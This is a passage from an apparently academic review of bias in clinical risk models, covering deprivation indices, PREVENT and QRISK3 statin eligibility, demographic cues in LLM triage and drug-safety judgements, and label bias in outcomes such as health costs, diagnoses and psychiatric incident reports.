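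The developers also have to decide how much weight to give each measure. One common method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measures that varies most from one area to another. If poor areas also tend to have many empty houses and few high school graduates, all three measures get large weights because they vary together. The method doesn't use health data, so the weights may not match how strongly each measure affects an outcome such as heart disease.

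Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues, in *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms*, recommend area indices because they are easy to obtain and well studied, but describe several pitfalls. Researchers designed the Social Deprivation Index to measure access to health care, but PREVENT uses it for a different purpose. Zip codes exist to deliver mail, and averaging across one can hide the differences between its rich and poor streets. Census tracts, which the government draws for statistics, are more uniform in population. A patient's current address may also reveal little about where they lived during the decades over which kidney disease and heart disease develop.

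The Social Deprivation Index contains no racial data, but it closely tracks an index that does. The index of concentration at the extremes is

(*A* − *P*) / *T*

where *A* is the number of affluent White residents in an area, *P* the number of low-income non-White residents and *T* the total population. Foryciarz and colleagues report that the two indices are 81% correlated across US census tracts, with more deprived areas having more low-income non-White residents relative to affluent White ones. Both indices include income, which must account for some of the overlap. In areas where neither of these groups predominates, the deprivation score can be almost anything. Even so, a patient's deprivation score contains a good deal of information about the race of the people who live nearby.

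### Treating an area's average as a person's own circumstances

Assigning every resident the area's average is wrong for most of them, and in a segregated city the errors differ by race. Suppose a city has a deprived neighbourhood and an affluent one, and 20% of racial group A and 80% of racial group B live in the deprived one. In both groups, 40% of people in the deprived neighbourhood are poor, compared with 10% in the affluent one. Poor people have a 10% risk of heart disease, and everyone else has a 5% risk. A model that uses only the neighbourhood predicts a 7% risk for everyone in the deprived one and 5.5% for everyone in the affluent one.

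| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True average risk | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Average prediction | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Average prediction for poor people (true risk 10%) | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Average prediction for everyone else (true risk 5%) | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| Share of poor people in the deprived neighbourhood | 50% | 94% |
| Share of everyone else in the deprived neighbourhood | 14% | 73% |

The model's average predicted risk is correct for each group, so checking averages would not reveal that it overestimates risk for better-off members of group B by 1.6 percentage points. That is more than twice the error for better-off members of group A. A clinic that offered extra help to everyone in the deprived neighbourhood would reach nearly all poor members of group B but only half of those in group A.

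*Racial Fairness of Individual- and Community-Level Proxies of Socioeconomic Status* (Makkad, Saini and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in records of 1,257,391 children born in Ohio between 2012 and 2021. The study's standard for low socioeconomic status was a birthing parent with less than 12 years of education. It tested how well two substitutes identified these families: a high score on a census-tract deprivation index, and the lack of private insurance.

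| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Low-education families with a high deprivation score | 81.1% | 53.7% |
| Other families with a high deprivation score | 59.6% | 19.0% |
| Low-education families without private insurance | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Other families without private insurance | 73.0% | 33.0% |

The deprivation index missed nearly half of the low-education White families and wrongly flagged most of the better-educated Black families as deprived. The median score for Black children whose parent had studied beyond high school was 0.44, the same as for White children whose parent had not finished it. Makkad and colleagues conclude that models using these measures will overestimate illness in Black children. They also warn that counting better-off Black families as deprived makes poverty look less harmful to Black children than it is, which could divert resources from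 those who need them.

Their standard is weak, though, because parental education is only one part of socioeconomic status, and a family can be poor even if the parent went to college. Most of the families without private insurance had Medicaid, which is mainly for people on low incomes, so some of the "wrongly" flagged Black families must have been poor in a way that the education measure missed. A neighbourhood can also affect health directly, through its clinics, food shops and air, and the area's value is the right measure of those effects. The study shows that the measures disagree more for Black families, but it cannot establish how much of the disagreement is error in the index.

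### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

The replacement of the Pooled Cohort Equations is the most prominent attempt to exchange race for a socioeconomic variable.

| | Pooled Cohort Equations (2013) | PREVENT (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 40 to 79 | 30 to 79 |
| Outcome | Heart attack or stroke | Heart attack or stroke, heart failure, or all of these combined |
| Inputs in both | Age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, blood pressure, blood pressure drugs, diabetes, smoking | The same |
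| Further inputs | Race | Kidney function, statin use |
| Optional inputs | None | Social Deprivation Index, average blood sugar, protein in the urine |

The heart failure version of PREVENT uses body mass index instead of cholesterol. PREVENT also estimates 30-year risk for people under 60.

The developers dropped race from the model partly because they worried that doctors would take a race term as a biological fact. They also held that race affects health through social conditions, and that a model could include measures of those conditions instead. They tried to do this with the deprivation index. The index is optional, partly because the developers had it for only some of the people in their data, and doctors can use the basic version without it.

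Adding the deprivation index changes little. *PREVENT Equations* (Razavi, Kohli and colleagues, 2024) reports that each optional input raised the follow-up version of AUROC by at most 0.004. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* calculated the index's effect on a 50-year-old woman with otherwise average covariates. Her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 1.6% in the least deprived areas and 2.0% in the most deprived. For a man of the same age, the range is 2.5% to 3.3%. Varying the woman's blood pressure across the range PREVENT accepts has a much larger effect, moving her risk from 1.4% to 8.2%. If Black patients have a much higher risk than their blood pressure, cholesterol and other covariates indicate, an index with such a small effect cannot make up the difference.

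### Who qualifies for a statin

When PREVENT appeared, US guidelines recommended a statin at a ten-year risk of 7.5%, a threshold that cardiologists had chosen for the older equations. Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024), estimated the effect of switching to PREVENT while keeping this threshold, by applying both sets of equations to 7,765 participants in a national health survey. The average estimated risk fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, and 14.3 million fewer US adults would take a statin or qualify for one (67.5 million instead of 81.8 million). The share who qualified fell by 9.9 percentage points among Black adults and 8.0 points among White adults.

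The same study estimated that these losses, together with a smaller loss of eligibility for blood pressure drugs, could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. This estimate assumes that PREVENT's risk predictions are accurate and that doctors would keep treating only about 40% of the people who qualify for statins. If PREVENT underestimates risk, the number would be higher.

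The survey data did not include the deprivation index. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) included it for 99.6% of 50,123 primary care patients in Nashville. The average risk estimate still fell more for Black patients (from 8.5% to 3.8%) than for White patients (from 7.5% to 3.6%). Among patients not yet on a statin, the number who qualified at the 7.5% threshold fell by 78% overall and by 81% among Black patients.

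Wright and colleagues then lowered the PREVENT threshold to 3%, expecting to offset the loss of eligibility. Compared with the older equations at a 7.5% threshold, eligibility rose by 32.7% among White patients but fell by 4.7% among Black patients. At the higher PREVENT threshold, nearly everyone had lost eligibility, which left little room for the groups to differ. The lower threshold restored eligibility mainly to patients who were not Black.

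Wright and colleagues also found that adding the deprivation index lowered the average score only in patients who were not Black, which narrowed the racial difference in how far scores fell. Narrowing the difference this way is a poor substitute for an accurate estimate, because a Black patient just below the threshold gains nothing when other people's scores go down.

The 2026 US cholesterol (dyslipidaemia) guideline adopted PREVENT and lower risk thresholds of 5% for a strong recommendation (class 1) and 3% for a weaker one (class 2). Class 2 also covers people aged 30 to 59 with a 30-year risk of at least 10% or LDL cholesterol of 160 to 189 mg/dL. Diao and colleagues (2026) used the basic version of PREVENT to compare the new rules with the 2018 guideline.

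| Change in the share of adults who take a statin or qualify for one | Class 1 only | Classes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 points | +6.2 points |
| White | −1.5 points | +12.5 points |
| Hispanic | −1.1 points | +12.1 points |
| Asian | −0.9 points | +11.0 points |
| All adults aged 30 to 79 | −1.6 points (3.0 million fewer) | +11.6 points (20.8 million more) |

Under the strong recommendation, the change almost closes the gap on one fairness measure, demographic parity. The share of adults who took a statin or qualified for one fell from 47.7% to 43.5% among Black adults and from 44.6% to 43.1% among White adults. But if Black adults really have a higher risk, equal shares mean that more of the people who need treatment go without it in that group. When the weaker recommendation is included, the order reverses. The study's figures imply that about 52% of Black adults and 50% of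 White adults qualified under the old rules, compared with about 58% and 62% under the new ones.

Diao and colleagues found that these changes did not differ meaningfully by income, insurance or education. They attribute the larger loss among Black adults mainly to the removal of the race term, which had raised Black adults' estimated risk. Adding an income variable is unlikely to fix an equation that lowers scores for Black patients at every income level.

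Most of the growth under class 2 comes from the 30-year estimate. The American College of Cardiology news item *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* reports a separate estimate of nearly 25 million newly eligible adults. About 16 million people aged 30 to 59 had a high 30-year risk but a 10-year risk below 3%. The 30-year estimate is the least tested part of PREVENT. The people in its development data were followed for about five years on average, so the 30-year figures are extrapolations, and nobody has yet observed whether they are equally accurate for Black and White adults.

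### Whether the lower scores are right for Black patients

Whether losing eligibility harms Black adults depends on whether the old scores were too high or the new ones are too low. There is good evidence that the old scores were too high. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs Health Care System* (2020) found that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated five-year risk in Black and White veterans of both sexes. The equations gave 13.6% of Black men and 18.6% of White men a score high enough for a statin when a model fitted to the veterans' own data put them below the threshold.

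PREVENT also does better than the older equations on several tests. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found it better calibrated for cardiovascular deaths in a nationally representative sample. In Downie and colleagues' Baltimore study, its AUROC was 0.77 for Black participants and 0.76 for White participants, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for the older equations. But AUROC measures only how well the equations rank patients by risk. The study could not check calibration because it had data only on deaths, and both sets of equations also predict non-fatal heart attacks and strokes.

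The best evidence of underestimation comes from Yan and colleagues' study of Californian patients. For heart attack and stroke, PREVENT's calibration slope was 1.21 in Black patients, 1.08 in White patients, 1.03 in Hispanic patients and 0.86 in Asian patients. A slope of 1.21 means that observed risk rises 21% faster than predicted risk. If the calibration line passes through zero, a patient whose true risk is 5% would score about 4.1% if Black and about 4.6% if White. Both scores would fall short of the strong recommendation for a statin, the Black patient's by more.

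The estimate for Black patients is less precise than the others because it comes from only 12,134 people and 631 events (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.33). The study also excluded many patients because their records lacked a cholesterol or kidney test, and they may have differed from those with complete records. Wright and colleagues cite an evaluation in another cohort, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, where PREVENT underestimated risk in White, Black and Hispanic participants. AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Accurately Predict 10-Year CVD Risk Across Diverse Groups* (2026) also reports some underestimation in White and Pacific Islander adults and slight overestimation in Asian adults. PREVENT therefore underestimates risk in other groups too, though in California the underestimation was greatest among Black patients.

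These findings are compatible. The Pooled Cohort Equations probably overestimated risk in most Black patients, which led to unnecessary prescriptions. PREVENT probably underestimates risk in some Black patients, which leads to missed prescriptions.

To measure the second error, researchers would need to compare predicted and observed risk in Black patients whose PREVENT scores are close to 3% or 5%, the thresholds at which the decision changes. A calibration slope over the whole range can be good even if predictions near those thresholds are poor. The study should count both fatal and non-fatal events, detect them equally well in every group, and follow people for a full ten years. It should also account for statins that patients start during follow-up, since *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that PREVENT underestimates risk in people who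 take none.

If about 5% of Black patients with a PREVENT score of 5% went on to have a heart attack or stroke, the score would be accurate and their loss of eligibility justified. If 6% did, PREVENT would be underestimating their risk, and the threshold would be too high for them. Reliably distinguishing 5% from 6% would take about 4,000 Black patients with scores near 5%, more than most cohorts contain. Comparing predicted and observed rates with and without the deprivation index would also show whether the index reduces the error.

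### Ethnicity, deprivation and mental illness in QRISK3

In Britain, by contrast, the cardiovascular risk calculator QRISK included neighbourhood deprivation from its launch in 2007, and its second version added self-identified ethnicity in 2008, according to Wright and colleagues. The 2017 version, QRISK3, keeps both. It also includes severe mental illness and the use of newer antipsychotics, neither of which is in PREVENT.

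Using these covariates together reduces the proxy problem, because the coefficients on deprivation and severe mental illness then absorb less of any ethnic difference in heart disease. With separate terms for the illness and the drug, a person with untreated schizophrenia still gets a higher estimate. However, the antipsychotic coefficient may still be confounded by indication, and an ethnicity term cannot correct a diagnosis that doctors missed.

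QRISK3 gives people of Pakistani origin a higher risk estimate than White people with the same covariates, and people of Black African or Black Caribbean origin a lower one, which may surprise American readers. A term for race or ethnicity summarises the living conditions, migration history and medical care of particular groups in a particular country, so developers cannot safely transfer it to another country's model. Using such a term also requires good records, because QRISK3 treats patients of unknown ethnicity as White and would underestimate risk for a Pakistani patient whose ethnicity was not recorded.

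### The same cues as text

QRISK3 and PREVENT have published coefficients for deprivation, so anyone can check how much it changes a score. A large language model has no such coefficient, so researchers have to add a detail about the patient to the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, did this for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Zhang used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the records of 220 visits to a Boston hospital. Each prompt gave the patient's age, sex, race, main complaint and vital signs, and asked for an urgency score from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Zhang then added a sentence about one of 32 proxy variables, such as insurance, housing, language or missed appointments. Each sentence had a favourable and an unfavourable version. For insurance,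 the patient either had comprehensive private cover or was uninsured and had put off care because of the cost.

For three-quarters of the proxies, the two versions produced significantly different average scores. Other proxies moved the score in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or unfavourable. Zhang concludes that the model was reacting to certain words without understanding them. That may be so, but the study did not test a neutral extra sentence, so the added text alone could have had the same effect. Some proxies were also medically relevant. A triage nurse might reasonably see more urgency in a patient who left hospital within the past two weeks or who is afraid of a violent partner.

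Zhang found that, at the same level of urgency, White patients in the hospital's records were more likely than Black patients to have arrived by ambulance. The model rated ambulance arrivals as more urgent, so it would tend to move White patients up the queue. Ambulance arrival is a plausible proxy for race here, but the study did not measure the resulting racial gap in scores. The ambulance sentence also mentioned a delay in finding transport, which could itself have made the case seem more urgent. Because every prompt stated the patient's race, the test does not show how the model would behave without it.

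*Robust or Suggestible?* (Liu, Zhang and Bala, 2025) tested models' judgements about drug safety using 1,000 reports about cancer patients from the FDA's database of suspected side effects. Each prompt gave the patient's age, sex, weight, disease and drug, and asked whether a particular side effect would happen. The researchers then added one of 25 personas, which covered education, marital status, employment, insurance, language, housing and religion. They also told the model to answer as a general practitioner, a specialist or a patient. The table shows how often two models answered "yes" in the general practitioner's role.

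| Persona | ChatGPT-4o | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless | 76.3% | 73.0% |
| Homeowner | 51.8% | 50.1% |
| No health insurance | 58.1% | 66.9% |
| Private health insurance | 49.6% | 49.1% |
| Did not finish high school | 59.8% | 73.7% |
| Postgraduate degree | 54.8% | 45.9% |

The figures that Liu and colleagues call accuracy measure how often each model predicted a side effect. Every case in the data was a reported side effect, so "yes" was always the correct answer, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The models scored higher for disadvantaged patients, but without patients who took the same drugs and had no side effect, nobody can tell whether the models overestimated the risk for homeless people or underestimated it for homeowners.

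The prompt probably exaggerated the differences. It stated that the answer was "yes" without a persona and then asked the model to reconsider in light of the persona, which invites a change. Some explanations were at least plausible, such as the suggestion that college graduates follow instructions about their medicines more closely, but others were not. For example, Bio-Medical-Llama predicted a lower risk of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, for a part-time worker because of "less exposure to workplace stressors".

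That model's most striking gap was by language. In the general practitioner's role, it predicted the side effect for 60.6% of Arabic speakers and 40.8% of English speakers with identical medical details, while ChatGPT-4o's answers differed by less than two percentage points. One of Bio-Medical-Llama's explanations included the claim that unnamed "previous studies" had shown Arabic-speaking patients to be more prone to abdominal pain. If an oncologist relied on such predictions, an Arabic speaker could lose an effective cancer drug that an English speaker with the same disease would receive.

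## Outcomes that record care received rather than illness

Labels usually come from the same records as the covariates and have the same gaps. If nobody records a patient's stroke or fall, the patient appears in the training data as someone who never had one. Such errors cause label bias when they differ between groups or vary with a covariate.

### How access to care enters a prediction

Let *r* be a patient's true risk of an outcome and *s* the chance that the outcome would reach the records. If nobody records the outcome by mistake, a model trained on the records learns to predict

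*r* × *s*

A covariate that affects only *s* therefore still changes the prediction. Suppose everyone has a 10% risk of a serious fall, and the records capture 90% of falls among insured patients and 60% among uninsured patients. The model predicts 9% for the insured and 6% for the uninsured, so lacking insurance appears to lower the risk of falling. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B have insurance, the average prediction is 8.4% in group A and 7.2% in group B. Both figures match the recorded rates, so checking calibration within groups would reveal no error. An uninsured patient would need a true risk of 15% to get the same score as an insured patient with a true risk of 10%.

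Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, cite a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. They argue that these entries have little to do with strokes and instead identify people who use a lot of health care. Doctors are more likely to notice and record a stroke in someone they see often.

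The harm to a group depends on how well the covariates identify its members. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same true risk, and 40% of group B's outcomes go unrecorded. If no covariate is correlated with group membership, the model underestimates everyone's risk by 20%. If the covariates identify group B perfectly, the model underestimates B's risk by 40% and estimates A's correctly.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested this interaction on seven datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They removed training records from the disadvantaged group, changed some of its positive labels to negative, and strengthened or weakened the proxies, then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing records did less harm than researchers usually assume, while combinations of label bias and proxies could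 do far more. Collecting more records from a neglected group may therefore achieve little if the new records miss the same outcomes. The team treated the original labels as correct, although some, such as records of reoffending, are probably biased themselves.

### Health costs as a measure of need

The best-known case of label bias in medicine involves commercial algorithms that US hospitals and insurers use to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra appointments and dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used, with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The algorithm's inputs included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs, but not race. Its label was each patient's total health care cost in the following year. The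 hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

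The scores were misleading because cost is a biased measure of illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that problems with transport, work and child care kept some patients from getting care, and that doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust of the health system also contributed.

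The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, but gave each a different label.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

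Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters because the programme is partly meant to save money.

The study's most quoted result, a rise in the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year after the prediction, so no real model could be expected to match it.

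Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% they would have made up if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

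The number of chronic conditions is still an imperfect label because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the study underestimated the gap in health, and a model trained on diagnoses keeps part of the bias.

### When an extra covariate makes predictions worse

Adding a covariate can make a model less accurate when the label is biased, although developers often assume that it can only help because a model can give no weight to a covariate that contains no useful information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that a new covariate improves predictions of the label but worsens predictions of the true outcome if, among patients who are alike on the other covariates, it is correlated with the label and either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in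 the opposite direction. The rule applies exactly to models in which the new covariate has a fixed coefficient.

In an invented example, 200 patients each have one previous bleed on record. Half have good access to care and half have poor access.

| | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of another bleed | 10% | 14% |
| Share of bleeds that reach the records | 90% | 50% |
| Recorded risk | 9% | 7% |
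| Prediction of a model without access | 8% | 8% |
| Prediction of a model with access | 9% | 7% |

Patients with poor access have a higher true risk because they have probably had other bleeds that nobody recorded. The model that includes access predicts the recorded risk perfectly but ranks the patients in the wrong order. A clinic that used it and had room to monitor 100 patients would choose 100 with good access, of whom 10 will bleed, over 100 with poor access, of whom 14 will.

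The general result of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also covers cases in which the two correlations have the same sign. Let *c* be the covariate's coefficient in a model trained on the label, *k* the coefficient it would have if the label were accurate, and *v* the variance of the covariate among patients who are alike on everything else. Adding the covariate changes the mean squared error for the true outcome by

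*v* × *c* × (*c* − 2*k*)

In the example, *v* is 0.25, *c* is 2 percentage points and *k* is −4 points, so the error rises by 5 squared percentage points, from 20 to 25. A covariate with a positive coefficient makes predictions worse whenever that coefficient is more than twice the true one. If good access raised the risk of a bleed by less than 1 point, a model that gave it a coefficient of 2 points would still predict better without it.

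Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and the other with the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographic variables. The smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

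The test removed past costs, age, sex and race together, so it cannot show which removal helped. Including race probably caused some of the harm, because a race term in a model trained on costs would reflect the lower spending on Black patients. Adding race improved the colorectal cancer model described earlier, but that model predicted whether participants developed cancer, which should depend less on access to care than spending does.

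A developer can calculate a covariate's correlation with the label but usually not with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome in a small sample or, if that is impossible, testing a range of assumptions about it. They took the second approach with 25,918 felony arrests, using rearrest as the label and simulating who really reoffended. The model improved when it left out whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area, if people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than people arrested elsewhere who were the same age and had as many past arrests. They also show that extra covariates generally still help when a label's errors are purely random.

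### Readmissions and diagnoses as labels

Many hospitals use a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, so that they can arrange follow-up care. Wang and colleagues applied their checklist to four such models (LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and one in the Johns Hopkins ACG system). They object that readmission measures the use of health care rather than the need for it, because it also depends on insurance, willingness to seek care and the resources of local hospitals. They warn that the models could underestimate the needs of people who get less care.

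The error could also go the other way. Black and poorer Americans have higher readmission rates than average, and some may return to hospital because they cannot get good care elsewhere. None of the validation studies that Wang and colleagues found compared the models' performance in Black and White patients, so the net effect on each group is unknown.

Researchers can measure how much a label misses by testing everyone, whether or not a doctor thought it necessary. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared blood test results for 186,449 participants in UK Biobank with the diagnoses and prescriptions in their medical records. UK Biobank is a British research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment.

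| Blood result in the range for | No diagnosis or treatment on record | Of these, share with one within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% |

Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test. When the clinic could test 10% of them, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on the blood results themselves. Testing the models against later diagnoses could also mislead. For one type of anaemia model, the version that best predicted who would get a diagnosis was the worst at identifying who had a low blood count at enrolment.

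Some gaps in the records were not mistakes, because one abnormal result does not establish a disease and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis. Of the participants with unrecorded anaemia who were retested several years later, only 26% still had a blood count in the anaemic range.

Disadvantaged groups were sometimes more likely to have a missing diagnosis added to their records. Among people with unrecorded anaemia, the share who had it on record within five years was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth of areas than in the least deprived, and 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Differences in severity did not explain this. For diabetes, however, recognition was slower in non-white participants after adjustment for other characteristics. Developers therefore cannot correct every diagnosis in the same way by assuming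 that disadvantaged patients always have worse records.

Few health systems test everyone, so developers usually have labels only for the patients doctors chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) reviews this problem and cites research in which evaluating a model only on tested patients gave a substantially biased estimate of how well it would work in practice. Treating untested patients as healthy keeps them in the data but mislabels those with undetected illness.

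### Harm from medicines

A drug reaction usually enters a safety database only if someone notices the harm and suspects the drug. The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and Britain's Yellow Card scheme collect reports of suspected reactions from health professionals, patients and drug companies. Neither counts the people who took a drug without harm. If women account for most reports about a drug, the drug may harm women more often, more women may take it, or women and their doctors may report more of its side effects.

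Racial differences in reporting are even harder to study. The FDA's published case files include the patient's age, sex and weight, but not race, income or neighbourhood. Researchers therefore cannot tell from these files alone whether a drug harms Black patients more often or whether their reactions go unreported.

Models trained on hospital records or insurance claims avoid one of these problems, because the records also include patients who took the drug and had no reaction. But these records still omit people who never reached care. In an invented example, 1,000 patients in each of two groups take an SSRI, and a model flags those at high risk of a serious bleed.

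| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who bled | 40 | 50 |
| Bleeds on record | 36 | 30 |
| Recorded bleeds that the model had flagged | 18 | 15 |
| Unrecorded bleeds that the model had flagged | 1 of 4 | 4 of 20 |
| Share of recorded bleeds flagged | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all bleeds flagged | 48% | 38% |

Group B has the higher true risk, 5% against 4%, but the lower recorded risk, 3.0% against 3.6%. A model that can identify the groups through proxies will give group B lower scores on average. If doctors prescribed a stomach-protecting drug when predicted risk reached 3.5%, they would be more likely to offer it to group A. An audit based on the records would find an equal opportunity gap of zero because it would omit the 16 unrecorded bleeds that the model missed in group B. The true gap is about 10 percentage points.

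Under-recording is probably worse for slow bleeds than for sudden ones. A patient who vomits blood is likely to go to hospital, but a small, persistent bleed in the gut may cause only tiredness and anaemia. In the UK Biobank study, 23% of the mildest cases of unrecorded anaemia were recognised within five years, compared with 54% of the most severe. Counting only severe bleeds would make the label depend less on access to care, but it would leave fewer cases to train the model on and ignore milder harm.

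How often patients are monitored also affects outcome labels. Some antipsychotics can disturb the heart's rhythm without causing symptoms, and only an ECG can detect this. Patients who have regular ECGs will therefore have more recorded disturbances than equally affected patients who have no ECGs. A model trained on those records will associate regular monitoring with higher risk and predict the lowest risk for patients who are not monitored.

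### Aggression on psychiatric wards

Some labels depend on staff judgement as well as patients' access to care. Psychiatric hospitals try to predict which patients will become violent so that staff can calm a situation before they need to use force. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* describes a model that predicted violent incidents among inpatients from doctors' and nurses' notes, with an AUROC of 0.79. Ward staff wrote both the notes and the incident reports, so a shared prejudice about a patient could affect both the covariates and the label.

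Staff's expectations can differ from what they later record, as Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) found at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto. They studied nurses' risk ratings rather than an algorithm, using records of 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients from 2016 to 2022. Nurses rated each patient's risk of violence or aggression over the next 24 hours on a standard scale, which covers signs such as irritability, impulsivity and unwillingness to follow directions. The researchers compared these ratings with the recorded incidents.

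*Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2024) reports that risk ratings and incidents agreed in 76% of cases. Most of these were patients with low ratings and no incident, and such agreement is easy to achieve when most patients are not violent. Accuracy was much lower for Black patients, patients who arrived with the police, and those in supported or unstable housing.

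Before adjustment, male patients were more likely than female patients to get a high rating without a violent incident, and Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients were more likely to than White patients. These associations shrank or disappeared when Dharma and colleagues adjusted for all the characteristics together. Patients brought in by police were still 2.14 times as likely as those who came by themselves to get a high rating without a violent incident. The risk was about three times as high for patients with bipolar disorder as for those with depression or anxiety.

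The adjusted results do not show that race was unimportant. If police are more likely to bring Black patients to hospital, race may affect the ratings partly through police admission, and adjusting for police admission removes that part of the effect from the estimate. Dharma and colleagues similarly attribute the racial differences mainly to systemic factors such as police involvement and housing.

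A high rating can also be correct when no violence follows, because nurses who expect violence may prevent it by talking to the patient, giving medication or moving other people away. A group in which violence is really more common will also have more false alarms, even if nurses assess everyone equally well (see the first section). The 2.14 figure is therefore consistent with prejudice against patients who arrive with the police, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to prejudice.

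A model trained on incident reports would avoid copying the nurses' ratings directly, but staff also decide what to report. Most would report a punch, but they would use more judgement about shouting or a raised fist. Suppose 10% of patients become aggressive whether or not they came with the police, and staff report 90% of incidents involving police-admitted patients and 60% of the others. The recorded rates would be 9% and 6%, and a model would learn to predict a 50% higher risk for police-admitted patients. Staff would then watch those patients more closely, notice more of their behaviour and write more reports, which would strengthen the association when the developer retrained the model.

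*Predictive care* (2023), the Toronto group's protocol for building fairer models, notes that no earlier study had examined which groups of patients were over-represented among false positives. Comparing error rates between groups would help, but if the incident reports are biased, the error rates will be too. To check the reports, a hospital could have independent observers record aggression on a sample of wards and compare their counts with the staff's.

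## Two audited models: bleeding on antidepressants and stroke in atrial fibrillation

In 2026, two researchers at the University of Arizona audited a model that predicts bleeding in patients taking SSRIs and one that predicts stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation. They found gaps between demographic groups and attributed most of them to comorbidities, medicines and socioeconomic factors rather than to group membership itself. They based this on a statistic called the u-value, which, in the form they used, cannot detect bias that enters a model entirely through proxies.

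Both models use data from All of Us, a US government research programme that aims to enrol at least a million adults, including many from groups that medical research has neglected. Participants share their health records and answer surveys about income, education and other matters that hospitals seldom record.

### Predicting bleeding on SSRIs

SSRIs can remove 80–90% of the serotonin from platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, which is one reason these drugs may cause bleeding. In *Using machine learning to develop a clinical prediction model for SSRI-associated bleeding*, Goyal, Ng and colleagues (2023) studied 10,362 All of Us participants who had taken at least one of seven SSRIs. They followed each patient from the first recorded exposure until a bleed, or until 90 days passed with no sign that the patient was still taking the drug. While taking the drug, 9.6% of participants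 had a recorded bleed.

The models used up to 88 covariates, including age, sex, previous bleeds, comorbidities, other medicines, income, education and insurance. They also included race and ethnicity, which "unaware" models leave out. For each drug, Goyal and colleagues tried four types of model. To find out which information mattered, they removed one group of related covariates at a time. They counted a group as important if removing it lowered the AUROC by more than 0.01 in at least three of the four types.

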